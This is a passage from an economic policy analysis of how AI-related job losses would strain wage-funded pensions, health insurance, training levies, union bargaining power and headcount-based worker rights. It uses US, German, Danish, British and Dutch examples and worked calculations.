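Most of these schemes help only people who have already worked. To claim US unemployment benefits, a person must be looking for a job and must have earned enough over a set period, generally 12 months. Recent graduates may be among the first people AI keeps out of work, but most of them can't claim, according to The New York Times. Independent contractors usually can't either because, according to Equitable Growth, taxes on traditional employers fund the system.

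A US retirement pension based on a person's own earnings normally requires about ten years of work. Social Security averages the person's best 35 years of earnings, adjusted for wage growth, and counts missing years as zero. Someone who starts work at 32 and retires at 67 can still fill all 35 years. Someone who earns the equivalent of $60,000 a year for 20 years instead of 35 has average earnings 43 percent lower but a pension only about 30 percent lower, because the formula replaces a larger share of low earnings.

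Germany ties pensions more closely to how much people pay in and for how long, so a slow start to a career lowers them more. Missing ten years of a 45-year career at average pay would reduce the pension by about 22 percent.

When young people are never hired, the pension losses fall first on workers or current retirees, and later on the people who were never hired. Suppose a million people in the example country never get a job. The pension scheme loses 10 billion a year in contributions over the 40 years they would have worked, then saves 20 billion a year in pensions over the 20 years they would have been retired. Ignoring interest and wage growth, both add up to 400 billion. At first, workers have to pay more or current retirees have to accept less. Decades later the scheme recovers the money, but only because a million old people have no pension. If the government then supports them from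 general taxes, taxpayers bear the cost instead.

### Health insurance from an employer

Much of American health insurance comes with a job, so people who lose their jobs can lose their coverage. German health insurance is vulnerable in its funding instead, because it depends on wages for money but provides treatment according to need, largely regardless of how much a person has paid in.

Americans who lose their jobs can often stay on their employer's health plan for a limited time under a law called COBRA, but a column in the Miami Herald points out that they must then pay the employer's share as well as their own. If a family's plan costs $27,000 a year, of which the employer used to pay $20,000, the family would now pay about $6,200 for 12 weeks of coverage. Florida's maximum unemployment benefit for those 12 weeks is $3,300.

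Employer health plans also make automation more attractive. If the example firm paid $20,000 a year toward insurance for each of the 40 people it dismissed, it saves another $800,000 a year, which brings the total to $3.3 million. The insurance contribution is about the same for a clerk as for an executive, so it is a larger share of the cost of employing lower-paid workers.

People without an employer's plan can buy coverage on the Affordable Care Act exchanges, which Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* treats as a model for benefits that stay with people between jobs. Some can get Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes. But *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman, 2026) reports that Congress made health and food benefits harder to get for people without jobs in 2025. Adding a work requirement to a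 program makes eligibility depend on work when it didn't before.

### Paying from general taxes, as Denmark does

A government can pay for pensions or health care without social contributions. Denmark collects almost none and pays a basic pension from general taxes. The amount depends on how long a person has lived in the country, so someone who has never had a job can still receive the pension.

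Denmark shows that a rich country can separate a basic pension from a person's work record. Its government still depends heavily on wages, because more than half of Danish tax revenue comes from personal income tax, which falls largely on pay. If Denmark's wage bill halved, no contribution fund would run out of money, but the treasury would lose a great deal of revenue. Many Danes also have workplace pensions that they and their employers pay into, and someone who is never hired doesn't build one up.

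The United States already does something similar within Medicare, its health program for older people. Payroll taxes provide most of the money for Medicare's hospital fund, which the Social Security Administration expects to run out in 2033. The Treasury covers about three quarters of the cost of doctors' services and prescription drugs, and patients' premiums cover most of the rest. Federal law requires both amounts to be adjusted every year to match costs, so Medicare's Trustees consider that part of the program adequately financed indefinitely. Its costs are also rising quickly, and taxpayers and patients pay more as a result.

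A shrinking wage base need not bankrupt a scheme, because the legislature can provide other money if it has any. The harder problem is what happens to people's claims on the scheme. The Sachverständigenrat Wirtschaft supports using taxes for benefits that nobody has paid contributions for, but it sees little case for charging contributions on non-wage income in schemes that replace lost wages. Someone who lives on dividends, for example, has no wage for a pension to replace.

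### Are earned benefits politically safer?

According to an aide, President Franklin Roosevelt defended payroll contributions on political grounds. He argued that people who had paid in would feel entitled to their pensions and that no politician could take them away.

The tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025 seems to support Roosevelt's view. It made food and health benefits harder to get for people without jobs, while giving people over 65 an extra tax deduction. The deduction even reduces the income tax retirees pay on their Social Security benefits, a tax that helps fund the program.

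However, retirees are also numerous and likely to vote, and they have kept Medicare's coverage of doctors' services even though general taxes fund most of it. Unemployment insurance is a better test of whether earning a benefit through work protects it, because its recipients have to earn it but are fewer and usually claim it only for a short time. Their work records have not protected them much. The New York Times reports that several states, including Kentucky and Iowa, have cut the number of weeks they pay benefits, and that the share of jobless people who receive them is close to a record low.

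Benefits that people don't earn have also lasted better than Roosevelt's argument would suggest. Dynan and colleagues find that US spending on benefit programs other than Social Security and the major health programs has shown no trend as a share of GDP over the past six decades, though who qualifies could have changed a lot without affecting the total.

Organized recipients may matter more than a contribution record. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes that unions run a new system of jobless benefits and retraining, partly to bring its users into contact with a union. If AI keeps many young people from building a contribution record, the voters with earned benefits to defend will increasingly be old, and the young will depend on what those voters are willing to grant them.

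## Training levies and first jobs

People learn much of their work from an employer, so young people who never get a first job miss that training as well as a contribution record. Many governments fund training through a training levy, a charge on employers that is usually a percentage of payroll.

### Why employers pay for each other's training

Suppose a firm spends 10,000 teaching a new employee to do accounts, which makes her worth 5,000 a year more to any employer in the business. A year later a rival hires her by offering 3,000 a year more. The firm has lost most of what it spent, and the rival gains 2,000 a year from training it didn't pay for. Every firm would rather be the rival, so too few train anyone. A levy makes all of them contribute to the cost of training.

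The economist Gary Becker gave a reason to doubt this in 1962. In the passage that *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) quotes, he argued that trainees, not firms, would pay for general training and collect the return. If employers compete hard enough, the accountant's pay rises by the full 5,000, so she has good reason to pay for her training by accepting low wages while she learns. The case for a levy therefore depends on rivals paying trained workers less than they are worth, or on trainees being unable to afford to work for so little.

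Minimum wages also limit how much of the cost a trainee can bear. According to *Budget 2026* (Chowen, 2026), the British minimum wage for apprentices rose by 21 percent in 2024, 18 percent in 2025 and 6 percent in 2026, or about 51 percent in all. It is now £8.00 an hour and will be £8.31 from April 2027.

### Four designs

| Country | Charge | Exemption | What employers can get back |
|---|---|---|---|
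| United Kingdom | 0.5% of payroll, minus £15,000 | Payrolls up to £3 million | In England, an account to spend on approved training |
| South Africa | 1% of payroll | Payrolls under R500,000 | Part of the levy, if the firm files a training plan |
| Denmark | A fixed amount per full-time employee | No payroll threshold | Pay that apprentices receive while at college |
| Singapore | 0.25% of monthly pay, from S$2 to S$11.25 per employee | No payroll threshold | Subsidized courses |

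The British and South African levies are based on total pay, and the Danish one is based on headcount. Singapore's levy is closer to Denmark's because it is capped for each worker. If a firm there replaces ten clerks on S$3,000 a month with two engineers on S$15,000, its levy falls 70 percent, from S$75 to S$22.50, although its payroll stays the same.

Denmark also charges employers extra if they take on too few apprentices. But the target depends on how many vocationally trained people a firm employs, so a firm with few workers would have a low target.

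England changed its training levy rules in August 2026, according to the government factsheet *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026). New money in an employer's account now expires after 12 months instead of 24, and the government no longer adds 10 percent to it. Once the account is empty, the employer pays 25 percent of the cost of training new apprentices aged 25 or over, up from 5 percent. The government pays the full cost of training new apprentices under 25.

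### The threshold and the example firm

Under the UK terms in *Pay Apprenticeship Levy*, the official guidance for employers, a firm owes 0.5 percent of its payroll minus a £15,000 allowance. The example firm owed £35,000 when its payroll was £10 million and owes £15,000 now that its payroll is £6 million. Its payroll has fallen by 40 percent and its levy by 57 percent, because the allowance stays the same size. The effect is strongest for firms just above the threshold and almost disappears for large employers.

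| Payroll before | Payroll after a 40% cut | Levy before | Levy after | Fall in levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | £3 million | £10,000 | £0 | 100% |
| £10 million | £6 million | £35,000 | £15,000 | 57% |
| £100 million | £60 million | £485,000 | £285,000 | 41% |

The levy also depends on how many firms share the work. If three unrelated startups with payrolls of £2 million each took over the example firm's business, they would pay no levy, although their combined payroll would match the slimmed-down firm's. A company can't avoid the levy by splitting itself up, because connected companies share one allowance. A British firm with 13 workers, the average for AI startups in Kim and Koning's Y Combinator sample, would owe nothing unless their pay averaged more than about £230,000.

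The national total shows no sign of falling so far. The levy raised £4.1 billion in 2024–25, according to a Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Apprenticeship Levy* (2026). According to another answer on Parallel Parliament, 36,900 employers paid it, up from 34,200 two years earlier. *DWP swerved apprenticeship overspend with mid-year cash boost* (Camden, 2026) gives a forecast of £4.5 billion for 2026–27.

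The Treasury sets the training budget separately from the levy's yield. Of the levy's £4.5 billion, England's apprenticeships get £3.3 billion and the other UK nations about £500 million, which leaves roughly £700 million with the Treasury. If every levy-paying employer's payroll shrank by a tenth, the levy would bring in about £500 million less. The Treasury could choose to absorb that loss without cutting any apprenticeships.

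### Money without places

An apprenticeship also needs an employer with junior work to offer, and England's experience suggests that money does not reliably produce such employers. England overspent its apprenticeship budget in 2024–25 and nearly overspent it again the next year. Yet Camden reports that the number of people aged 16 to 24 starting an apprenticeship has fallen by around 40 percent over the past decade. Employers spent much of the money on established staff, including management courses that the government has now stopped funding.

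Apprenticeship starts rose 4 percent to 353,500 in 2024/25, according to the Learning and Work Institute's *Responding to the full year apprenticeships data release*. But starts at the intermediate level, where people with few qualifications often begin, fell 7 percent, and 4,000 fewer people under 19 started. Official figures on Explore Education Statistics show very few advertised vacancies in 2025/26. Most of the ten-year decline came before employers could have used generative AI, so AI can't be its main cause.

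The British government is now paying employers to take on young people. An 18-year-old apprentice who works 35 hours a week at the minimum rate earns about £14,600 a year. A small employer can claim £1,000 because of the apprentice's age and, since October 2026, another £2,000 for making the hire. Together, these payments cover about a fifth of the wages. If the apprentice would have done work that AI now does for almost nothing, the employer still pays the remaining £11,600 and gets little in return.

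The government's new offers include an apprenticeship for administrative assistants aged 16 to 24. Online adverts have fallen by 22 percent for administrative jobs and 23 percent for customer service jobs, according to Bank Underground's *Canaries in the column?* (2026). Adverts fell by 15 percent in the third of occupations most exposed to AI and by 6 percent in the third least exposed. The general hiring slump probably accounts for at least 6 percentage points of the 15 percent fall, so AI might explain up to 9 points.

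In a May 2026 survey of 1,001 British businesses, 24 percent of small firms and around 60 percent of larger ones said AI and automation had reduced the number of jobs available, according to Allwork.Space. More than a third had cut entry-level jobs (Lancaster University's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*). But Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* describes some firms keeping junior work but giving it to school-leavers, who cost less than graduates.

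### Payroll evidence on young workers

The best-known evidence on first jobs comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, update a paper they first released in August 2025. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks, then compare workers of the same age across the groups.

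Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and overall employment in the sample grew.

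Firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case:

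- The most exposed occupations employ many graduates. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated decline in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, from 18 to 9 percent. But AI may be particularly good at what people learn in college, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.
- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Their relative position has dropped about 30 points since mid-2020, and about 13 of those points only undid the boom.
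- The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of about 2 percent between 2022 and 2024, when the ADP records show 13 percent. The two agree closely for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration.

The case for AI is therefore strongest in office-based industries, and 19 percent is too uncertain to apply to the whole economy.

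### Other explanations for the missing hires

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) places the start of the decline too early for generative AI to have caused it. That is a good objection to blaming AI for the whole decline, but it is less persuasive about the years since 2022. If exposed jobs were only falling back from the pandemic boom, the decline should have stopped once they returned to their 2019 level.

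Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports that Lee Tucker, a Census Bureau economist, used government data to find a 12.4 percent decline in employment at ages 22 to 24. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy, which leaves a decline of at least about 9 percent that monetary policy does not explain.

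Remote work is a stronger rival explanation, because jobs that can be done from home are often ones that AI can help with, and beginners are harder to supervise at a distance. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakens after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with ADP's records and still found a link to AI. The disagreement seems to come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts.

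If AI is causing the decline in junior hiring, the decline should be largest where firms use AI. In Denmark, the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage employees to use AI. In the United States, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states that use Anthropic's Claude the most. I find the Danish comparison more informative because American states differ in many other ways. However, a Danish firm might cut junior hiring because it expects to use AI later.

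Some studies find no special problem for the young. Rost and Stephany cite data from 110 economies in which job adverts fell in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones. Johnston and Makridis, whose research the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) summarizes, find that US sectors more exposed to AI gained employment through 2024. Their result doesn't contradict the payroll records, because a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners.

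### Training less because of what AI may do later

Firms and students may also stop investing in a skill before AI can replace it, which is known as anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose training an employee costs a firm 30,000 and brings in 10,000 a year for five years, for a profit of 20,000. If the firm expects AI to take over the task after two years, it would earn back only 20,000 and lose 10,000, so it doesn't train anyone, even though AI can't yet do the work. Even if the firm is unsure, training loses money on average once the firm puts the chance of automation after two years above two thirds.

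A student who started a four-year degree in 2026 and believed the AI Futures Project's forecasts would have to wonder whether the job it trains them for would still exist in 2030. If the forecasts put students off training and turn out to be wrong, fewer people will have the skill, their pay will rise, and firms will have more reason to automate the work.

Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, and to reduce their hiring of beginners significantly more. In an experiment, the researchers asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, either for standardized tasks or for tasks that call for judgment. Managers given the judgment tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The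 study measured managers' intentions rather than their actual hiring, but the results suggest that beginners are most at risk when firms give them only routine work.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) finds that within the most exposed occupations, the tasks listed in junior job adverts have shifted furthest away from what AI can do. This shift keeps some junior jobs open but makes them harder to get without experience.

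The evidence on training itself points the other way. In an experiment in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), employers who received information about automation became about 5 percentage points more likely to plan further training, from a baseline of 76 percent. But these plans were for existing staff, and a firm could train all of them to use AI and still hire no beginners.

If hiring does stay low, the shortage will be hard to see at first. If a profession with a steady intake and 35-year careers takes in 19 percent fewer beginners a year for a decade, its total membership falls by only about 5 percent, but it has 19 percent fewer people with five to ten years' experience. The Digital Economist's *The First-Rung Problem* calls this the missing cohort and predicts that employers will notice it in the 2030s. The forecast assumes that young people who miss out on these jobs don't learn the same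 skills elsewhere. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) cites a finding that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms, but notes that such evidence doesn't track where the juniors end up.

### Could AI teach what the first job taught?

AI tutors and simulated practice might replace some of this learning. Airlines already use simulators to train pilots for emergencies that few will ever face. A trainee lawyer could practice against an AI opponent a hundred times before negotiating with a human one.

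Less experienced workers often gain the most from AI assistance, according to research that Rost and Stephany review. But that research measures how well people work with AI, not what they can do without it. *Managing the Human Fallback* reviews evidence that relying on automation can erode the skills people need when it fails. In one study, AI made consultants more productive on tasks it could handle, but less productive on tasks it couldn't, because they followed its answers too closely. A tutor that makes trainees attempt the work first might avoid this, but these studies didn't test one.

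AI tutors also seem best suited to teaching written knowledge. In the ADP records, young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on such knowledge, while experienced workers have done better where people learn through practice and mentoring. So AI tutors could end up mainly teaching beginners the part of the job for which employers have less need of them. Simulations are more promising for teaching the rest of the job, if they are realistic enough.

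Somebody would also have to pay for the practice. A trainee who costs 30,000 a year and does useful work worth 20,000 costs the employer a net 10,000. In a simulator the trainee produces nothing, so the full 30,000 and the cost of the simulator have to come from elsewhere. A training levy could provide some of the money, but the example firm now pays £20,000 a year less into the British levy.

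## Unions, strikes and worker representation

A government can't restore the leverage a union loses when an employer stops needing its members, although it can use other taxes to make up for a smaller training levy.

### Position and organization

In *Working Class Power, Capitalist Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (1999), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguishes two kinds of worker power. Structural power comes from workers' place in the economy, either because labor is scarce or because they do a job that a key industry can't run without. Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) calls the first form marketplace bargaining power and the second workplace bargaining power. Associational power comes from acting together, through unions, political parties, works councils (bodies that employees elect to represent them inside a firm) or employee seats on company boards.

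Workers can have one kind of power without the other. The few engineers who run a power grid could black out a city, but without a union each may be afraid to walk out alone. A museum's guides may have a well-run union, but the museum might save more in wages during a strike than it loses in ticket sales.

AI mainly affects structural power, at least at first. A union can keep all its members while their employer learns to operate without them, so membership figures may not show that the union's bargaining position has weakened.

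### Dues

Unions get most of their money from members' dues, which may be a flat fee or a percentage of pay. Suppose everyone at the example firm belongs to a union that charges 1 percent of pay. When the firm dismisses 40 of its 100 workers, the union's income there drops from 100,000 to 60,000 a year.

If two engineers replace ten clerks for the same total pay, the union collects as much in dues as before only if the engineers join. In the United States they probably wouldn't, since just 1.3 percent of employees in professional and technical services belong to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026).

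Unions also use dues to replace part of strikers' lost wages. Losing members doesn't necessarily make a union less able to do this. A strike fund of 1 million that pays each striker 500 a week lasts 20 weeks with 100 members and 33 weeks with 60. But a smaller union will have more trouble paying fixed costs, such as lawyers, negotiators and the organizers who recruit at other firms.

### What a strike is worth

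A simple model of bargaining treats pay as the worker's fallback, meaning what they could get elsewhere, plus a share of what a strike would cost the employer:

wage = fallback + share × (1 − fraction of output that AI keeps going) × cost of a full stoppage per striker

Suppose workers at the example firm could each earn 60,000 a year elsewhere. A full stoppage would cost the firm 80,000 per striker at a yearly rate, and the union is strong enough to win half of that. Pay is then 60,000 plus 40,000, or 100,000, which is the firm's actual average.

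| Output that AI keeps going in a strike | Cost to the firm per striker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 90% | 8,000 | 64,000 |

Each part of the formula reflects a different source of power. The fallback depends on how scarce labor is, the cost of a stoppage on the workers' position, and the share on their organization. Once a strike costs the employer little, better organization can't raise pay much. If AI keeps 90 percent of output going, a union that could win the whole 8,000 instead of half would raise pay only from 64,000 to 68,000. Increasing the fallback by 10,000 raises pay by 10,000 whatever AI can do, but the fallback is likely to shrink if other firms are also using AI in place of employees.

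The table may understate the damage, because a firm doesn't pay people while they are on strike. Suppose the 80,000 per striker consists of 180,000 in lost sales minus 100,000 in unpaid wages. If AI saves half of those sales, the firm loses 90,000 in sales but still keeps the 100,000 in wages, so it gains 10,000 per striker from the strike. But AI that copes for a week may not cope for three months, as errors and unusual cases pile up with nobody to handle them.

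A strike at The New York Times in November 2024 shows that output can continue without the strikers. About 600 technology workers walked out the day before the US presidential election. The website and its live election forecast kept running, and a week later the strikers went back without a contract, though they reached a tentative deal in December. Ordinary software was enough to keep the site up. AI that could also repair faults and build new features would let an employer hold out longer.

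### A bottleneck in Rotterdam

Automation can also increase the power of the workers who remain. Suppose AI takes over 90 of the 100 jobs at the example firm, but the other ten workers can still shut the whole firm down. A full stoppage still costs the firm money at a rate of 8 million a year, which is now 800,000 per striker. Each worker's pay, half of that plus the fallback, comes to 460,000, but the firm's total payroll falls from 10 million to 4.6 million.

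The port of Rotterdam has a bottleneck of this kind. According to *Robots On the Loading Dock*, driverless vehicles and automated cranes move and stack containers there. One operator officially opened a fully automated terminal in April 2015 (Fortune, 2015). But people called lashers still have to secure containers on the ships and release them.

In October 2025, about 700 lashers went on strike and brought the port of Rotterdam to a standstill, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation, to which their union belongs. The strikers worked for two outside contractors, but container work mostly stopped at the port's four main terminals, whose operators are listed in The Maritime Executive (2025). Lashers normally handle 17,000 full import containers a day, a port spokesperson says in Maritime Professional's *Ship Backlog Grows Amidst Lashers' Strike at Rotterdam Port* (2025).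 That is about 24 per striker. The number of waiting ships doubled to 13, although a storm had caused most of the increase.

The strike didn't stop everything. Terminals went on handling barges, trains and trucks, which need no lashing, according to Axxess International's *Freight News* (2025).

The lashers wanted an additional 7 percent wage increase, according to Bloomberg's *Strikes Worsen Shipping Congestion at Europe’s Two Biggest Ports* (2025). That is a modest demand from workers who can close Europe's largest port, and one reason may be that they couldn't keep it closed. Courts and governments have more reason to step in when a small group can do more damage to everyone else. The strike began on a Wednesday afternoon, and a court order had suspended it by the following Monday morning, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *Rotterdam Port strike suspended* (2025). The lashers could strike again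 the next weekend if talks made no progress.

The employer also has a strong reason to remove a bottleneck. If the example firm pays its last ten workers 460,000 each, it could save up to 4.6 million a year by automating their jobs too. Ten people in a strong bargaining position can also win an excellent contract that does nothing for the 90 who have left.

### Robots and union membership

Most of the evidence on automation and unions is about industrial robots. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) combines survey answers with census data to estimate union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, by region and industry in 15 Western European countries from 2002 to 2018. It then compares regions by how many robots were adopted in the industries they had specialized in before robots became common. Because strong unions might lead firms to buy robots,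 the paper also isolates the part of robot adoption that worldwide advances in computing could explain.

Regions with more exposure to robots lost union density. An extra 17 robots per 100,000 workers, or one standard deviation, lowered density by about 0.18 percentage points. This is about half a year of the usual decline, which was about 0.38 points a year. The effect equals 34.4 percent of a standard deviation in density, because density varied very little after adjustment for national trends and differences between regions.

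Agnolin and colleagues find no clear drop in union density within the industries that adopted robots. Density fell because employment moved from heavily unionized factories to less unionized services. They add that European manufacturers mostly cut jobs by hiring less, and new hires are less likely than existing staff to be union members. For example, a firm might have 100 employees, 80 of them union members. If 20 employees leave, including ten members, and the firm doesn't replace them, density rises from 80 to 88 percent even though the union has lost ten members. AI could have the same effect where it slows hiring, so the number of members is a better warning sign than density.

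*Blame the Robots?* (Haapanala, Parolin and Marx, 2022) covers almost the same years and reaches the opposite conclusion. It studied individual workers in 18 European countries and the United States and found no significant link between automation and falling union membership. In its data, people in jobs at high risk of automation were no more likely than others to belong to a union. Teachers and health professionals were among the most likely to be members, so a shift from routine work toward such jobs would have slowed the decline. The two studies disagree about whether the jobs people moved into were less unionized than the jobs that disappeared. Because the effect in the first study is so small, the practical difference between them is smaller than their titles suggest.

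*Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) compared US congressional districts between 2004 and 2014, using robot adoption in Europe to isolate the effect of better technology. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the unionized share of workers by 0.07 percentage points. Private-sector membership fell by 1.3 points over the same period. Balcázar argues that automation weakens unions by making strikes cheaper for employers, as in the bargaining model, but finds no effect on strikes. This doesn't rule out the mechanism, because a weaker union might settle for less without striking less often.

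Results for robots may be a poor guide to AI, which affects different jobs. Robots replaced people in factories, where unions were strong. AI is best at office work, and in the United States only 0.8 percent of employees in finance and 1.2 percent in insurance are union members. If 5 million jobs with insurance's membership rate disappeared, the national membership rate would rise from 10.0 to 10.3 percent, even though unions would lose 60,000 members. In countries where office workers are more unionized, the national rate could fall.

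Unions can also speed up the loss of the jobs they are trying to protect. Leon Huetsch finds that in US local labor markets since 1980, employment fell faster where more of the workers exposed to automation belonged to unions, and young workers lost more relative to older ones. When unions make dismissals expensive, firms stop hiring instead, sometimes before the new technology arrives. In Huetsch's model, unions reduce older workers' losses from automation by up to 4 percent of their consumption, but people who enter the occupation during the change are worse off. A union that bargains hard over AI could therefore make entry-level jobs even scarcer.

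### Law and the long decline

American unions had lost most of their private-sector members long before generative AI.

| Year | Union members, % of US private-sector employees |
|---|---|
| 1953 | 35.7 |
| 1973 | 24.5 |
| 1983 | 16.5 |
| 2000 | 9.0 |
| 2019 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 5.9 |

The 2025 figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the others are from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with ties to unions. The 1953 figure comes from unions' financial reports and the later ones from household surveys, so the series isn't perfectly consistent. Still, all but about 0.3 points of the fall came before 2020.

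In a 2020 report for the Economic Policy Institute, Lawrence Mishel, Lynn Rhinehart and Lane Windham blame employers' resistance and weak labor law for the decline of American unions. To unionize, American workers usually have to win a workplace election and then negotiate a first contract. In 1966–68, 0.46 percent of the workforce did both, compared with 0.17 percent in 1978–80. Over the 1970s, employers hired many more anti-union consultants and faced many more charges of illegal conduct, such as firing union activists. The penalties were too small to deter employers.

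Mishel and colleagues attribute less than a fifth of the decline in union membership to the shrinking share of manufacturing jobs. Membership also collapsed in grocery stores, construction and bus transportation, where robots are very unlikely to have been the cause. Brookings' *Shifts in Private Sector Union Participation* also finds that most of the decline happened within industries and within states.

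This is strong evidence against the idea that unions declined mainly because factories did. It is weaker evidence against the idea that technology in general caused the decline, because computers can make strikes less costly for employers without moving workers to a different industry. A study by the sociologist Tali Kristal suggests that computers and union decline worked together to reduce workers' share of income. Investment in computers reduced that share only in industries where unions had declined significantly.

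In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) conclude that governments should respond to AI by strengthening workers' bargaining power in general. They recommend better social insurance, low unemployment and fewer barriers to forming a union. In the bargaining model, the first two raise workers' fallback, which helps at any level of automation. Making unions easier to form raises the share that workers win, which helps only while a strike is expensive for the employer. Strikes were expensive for most of the period that EPI studied, so labor law could make a great difference. If AI can keep 90 percent of output going during a strike, good labor law will achieve much less.

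Union representation in the United States hasn't visibly declined yet. Unions represented 16.5 million American workers in 2025, 463,000 more than a year earlier and the most in 16 years, according to EPI's *Union membership rose in 2025*. The share of workers represented by unions rose only from 11.1 to 11.2 percent.

### Rights that start at a headcount

The law also gives workers some influence that doesn't depend on striking, though much of it applies only to firms above a certain size.

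| Country | Right | Number of employees at which it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | To elect a works council | 5 |
| Germany | To negotiate over major changes, such as closing a department | More than 20 |
| Germany | A third of the seats on the supervisory board | More than 500 |
| Germany | Half of the seats on the supervisory board | More than 2,000 |
| Sweden | Seats on the company board | 25 |
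| United States | 60 days' notice of a mass layoff | 100 |

These thresholds measure a company's size by its number of employees, which was a reasonable guide when large companies needed large workforces. Suppose a German company has 2,400 employees and uses AI to produce the same output with 1,440. The employees' share of seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers, falls from half to a third. If a company goes from 600 employees to 360, its employees lose their seats.

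A firm with few employees can have very large sales and still fall below the threshold. At $300,000 of revenue per employee, a company with 500 employees has sales of $150 million. At Anthropic's recent figure of about $6.7 million per employee, it would have sales of more than $3.3 billion, and German law would still not require it to have any employees on its board. Anthropic, with 5,300 people, is well above all of these thresholds. But German board rules generally count only employees in Germany, so if an AI supplier does all its work for German customers from California, the employees doing that work do not count.

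The American rule on layoffs would not require the example firm to give notice either. The firm had 100 full-time employees, just enough for the federal law to cover it, but a layoff normally counts only if at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs, and the firm dismissed 40. With 60 employees left, it is no longer covered and could close completely without giving federal notice. Some states have stricter rules.

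Works councils are less vulnerable to shrinking workforces than employee board seats are, because a German firm needs only five permanent employees to have a council. But employees have to choose to elect one, and its size depends on how many people the firm employs. Legislators could base all these rights on revenue instead of headcount. That would keep employees on the boards of firms with few workers, though it wouldn't help people whom those firms never hire.

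### What unions have won on AI

Most contract clauses on AI and automation protect people who already have jobs. In Germany, a telecommunications union won agreements that limit managers' access to data on individual workers' performance, according to Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*. The agreements also require the employer to use automation to reduce subcontracting before using it in ways that affect its own employees. This protects the employees but shifts the risk of losing work to contractors' staff. The Rotterdam lashers also work for contractors.

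Lolita De Palma reports that an older clause at the hotel company Marriott requires the company to give notice before it expands its use of technology. Notice alone doesn't save jobs, but it gives a union time to bargain before a new system is working, while a strike would still cost the employer a lot.

Hollywood's screenwriters won broader protection from AI in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. Studios can't make them use AI, and can't use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The agreement protects writers on the scripts that studios commission, but doesn't require studios to commission any particular number.

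In 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts protected their position more directly by ratifying a contract that bars port equipment that runs without a human operator. The ban limits how much cargo the employer could keep moving during a strike, which helps preserve the union's leverage for when the contract expires. Few unions are strong enough to win such a clause, and this one may encourage shippers to use other ports.

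Other unions are still asking for protections against AI. Members of the New York Times Guild rallied for stronger ones in May 2026 (Smith, 2026, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*). At the insurer AIG in Israel, talks on a new collective agreement have stalled, and the union fears that an AI pilot program will lead to job losses (The Jerusalem Post, *Labor dispute at AIG*).

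Union contracts cover only about one American worker in nine. A new competitor without a union can take customers from a unionized firm by using AI in the ways that firm has agreed not to.

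## Replacing wages as a source of public money

Any replacement for taxes on wages has to raise enough money, but it also changes who could withhold that money from the state. A state funded by taxes on wages needs people to keep working, so in principle millions of workers could withhold revenue by refusing to work. If the money comes from AI instead, AI's owners can withhold it by moving their profits or investing less. It then matters whether anyone else gains the power to withhold revenue.

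### Taxing spending first and AI's capital later

Korinek and Lockwood work out which taxes would still raise money if machines could do almost all paid work. In their model, the most that wage taxes can raise, as a share of output, is L ÷ (1 + εL), where L is the labor share and ε measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and the labor share is 60 percent, the limit is 46 percent of output. If the labor share falls to 20 percent, the limit is 18 percent, and reaching it would take a 91 percent tax on wages. All US taxes now raise about 25 percent of GDP.

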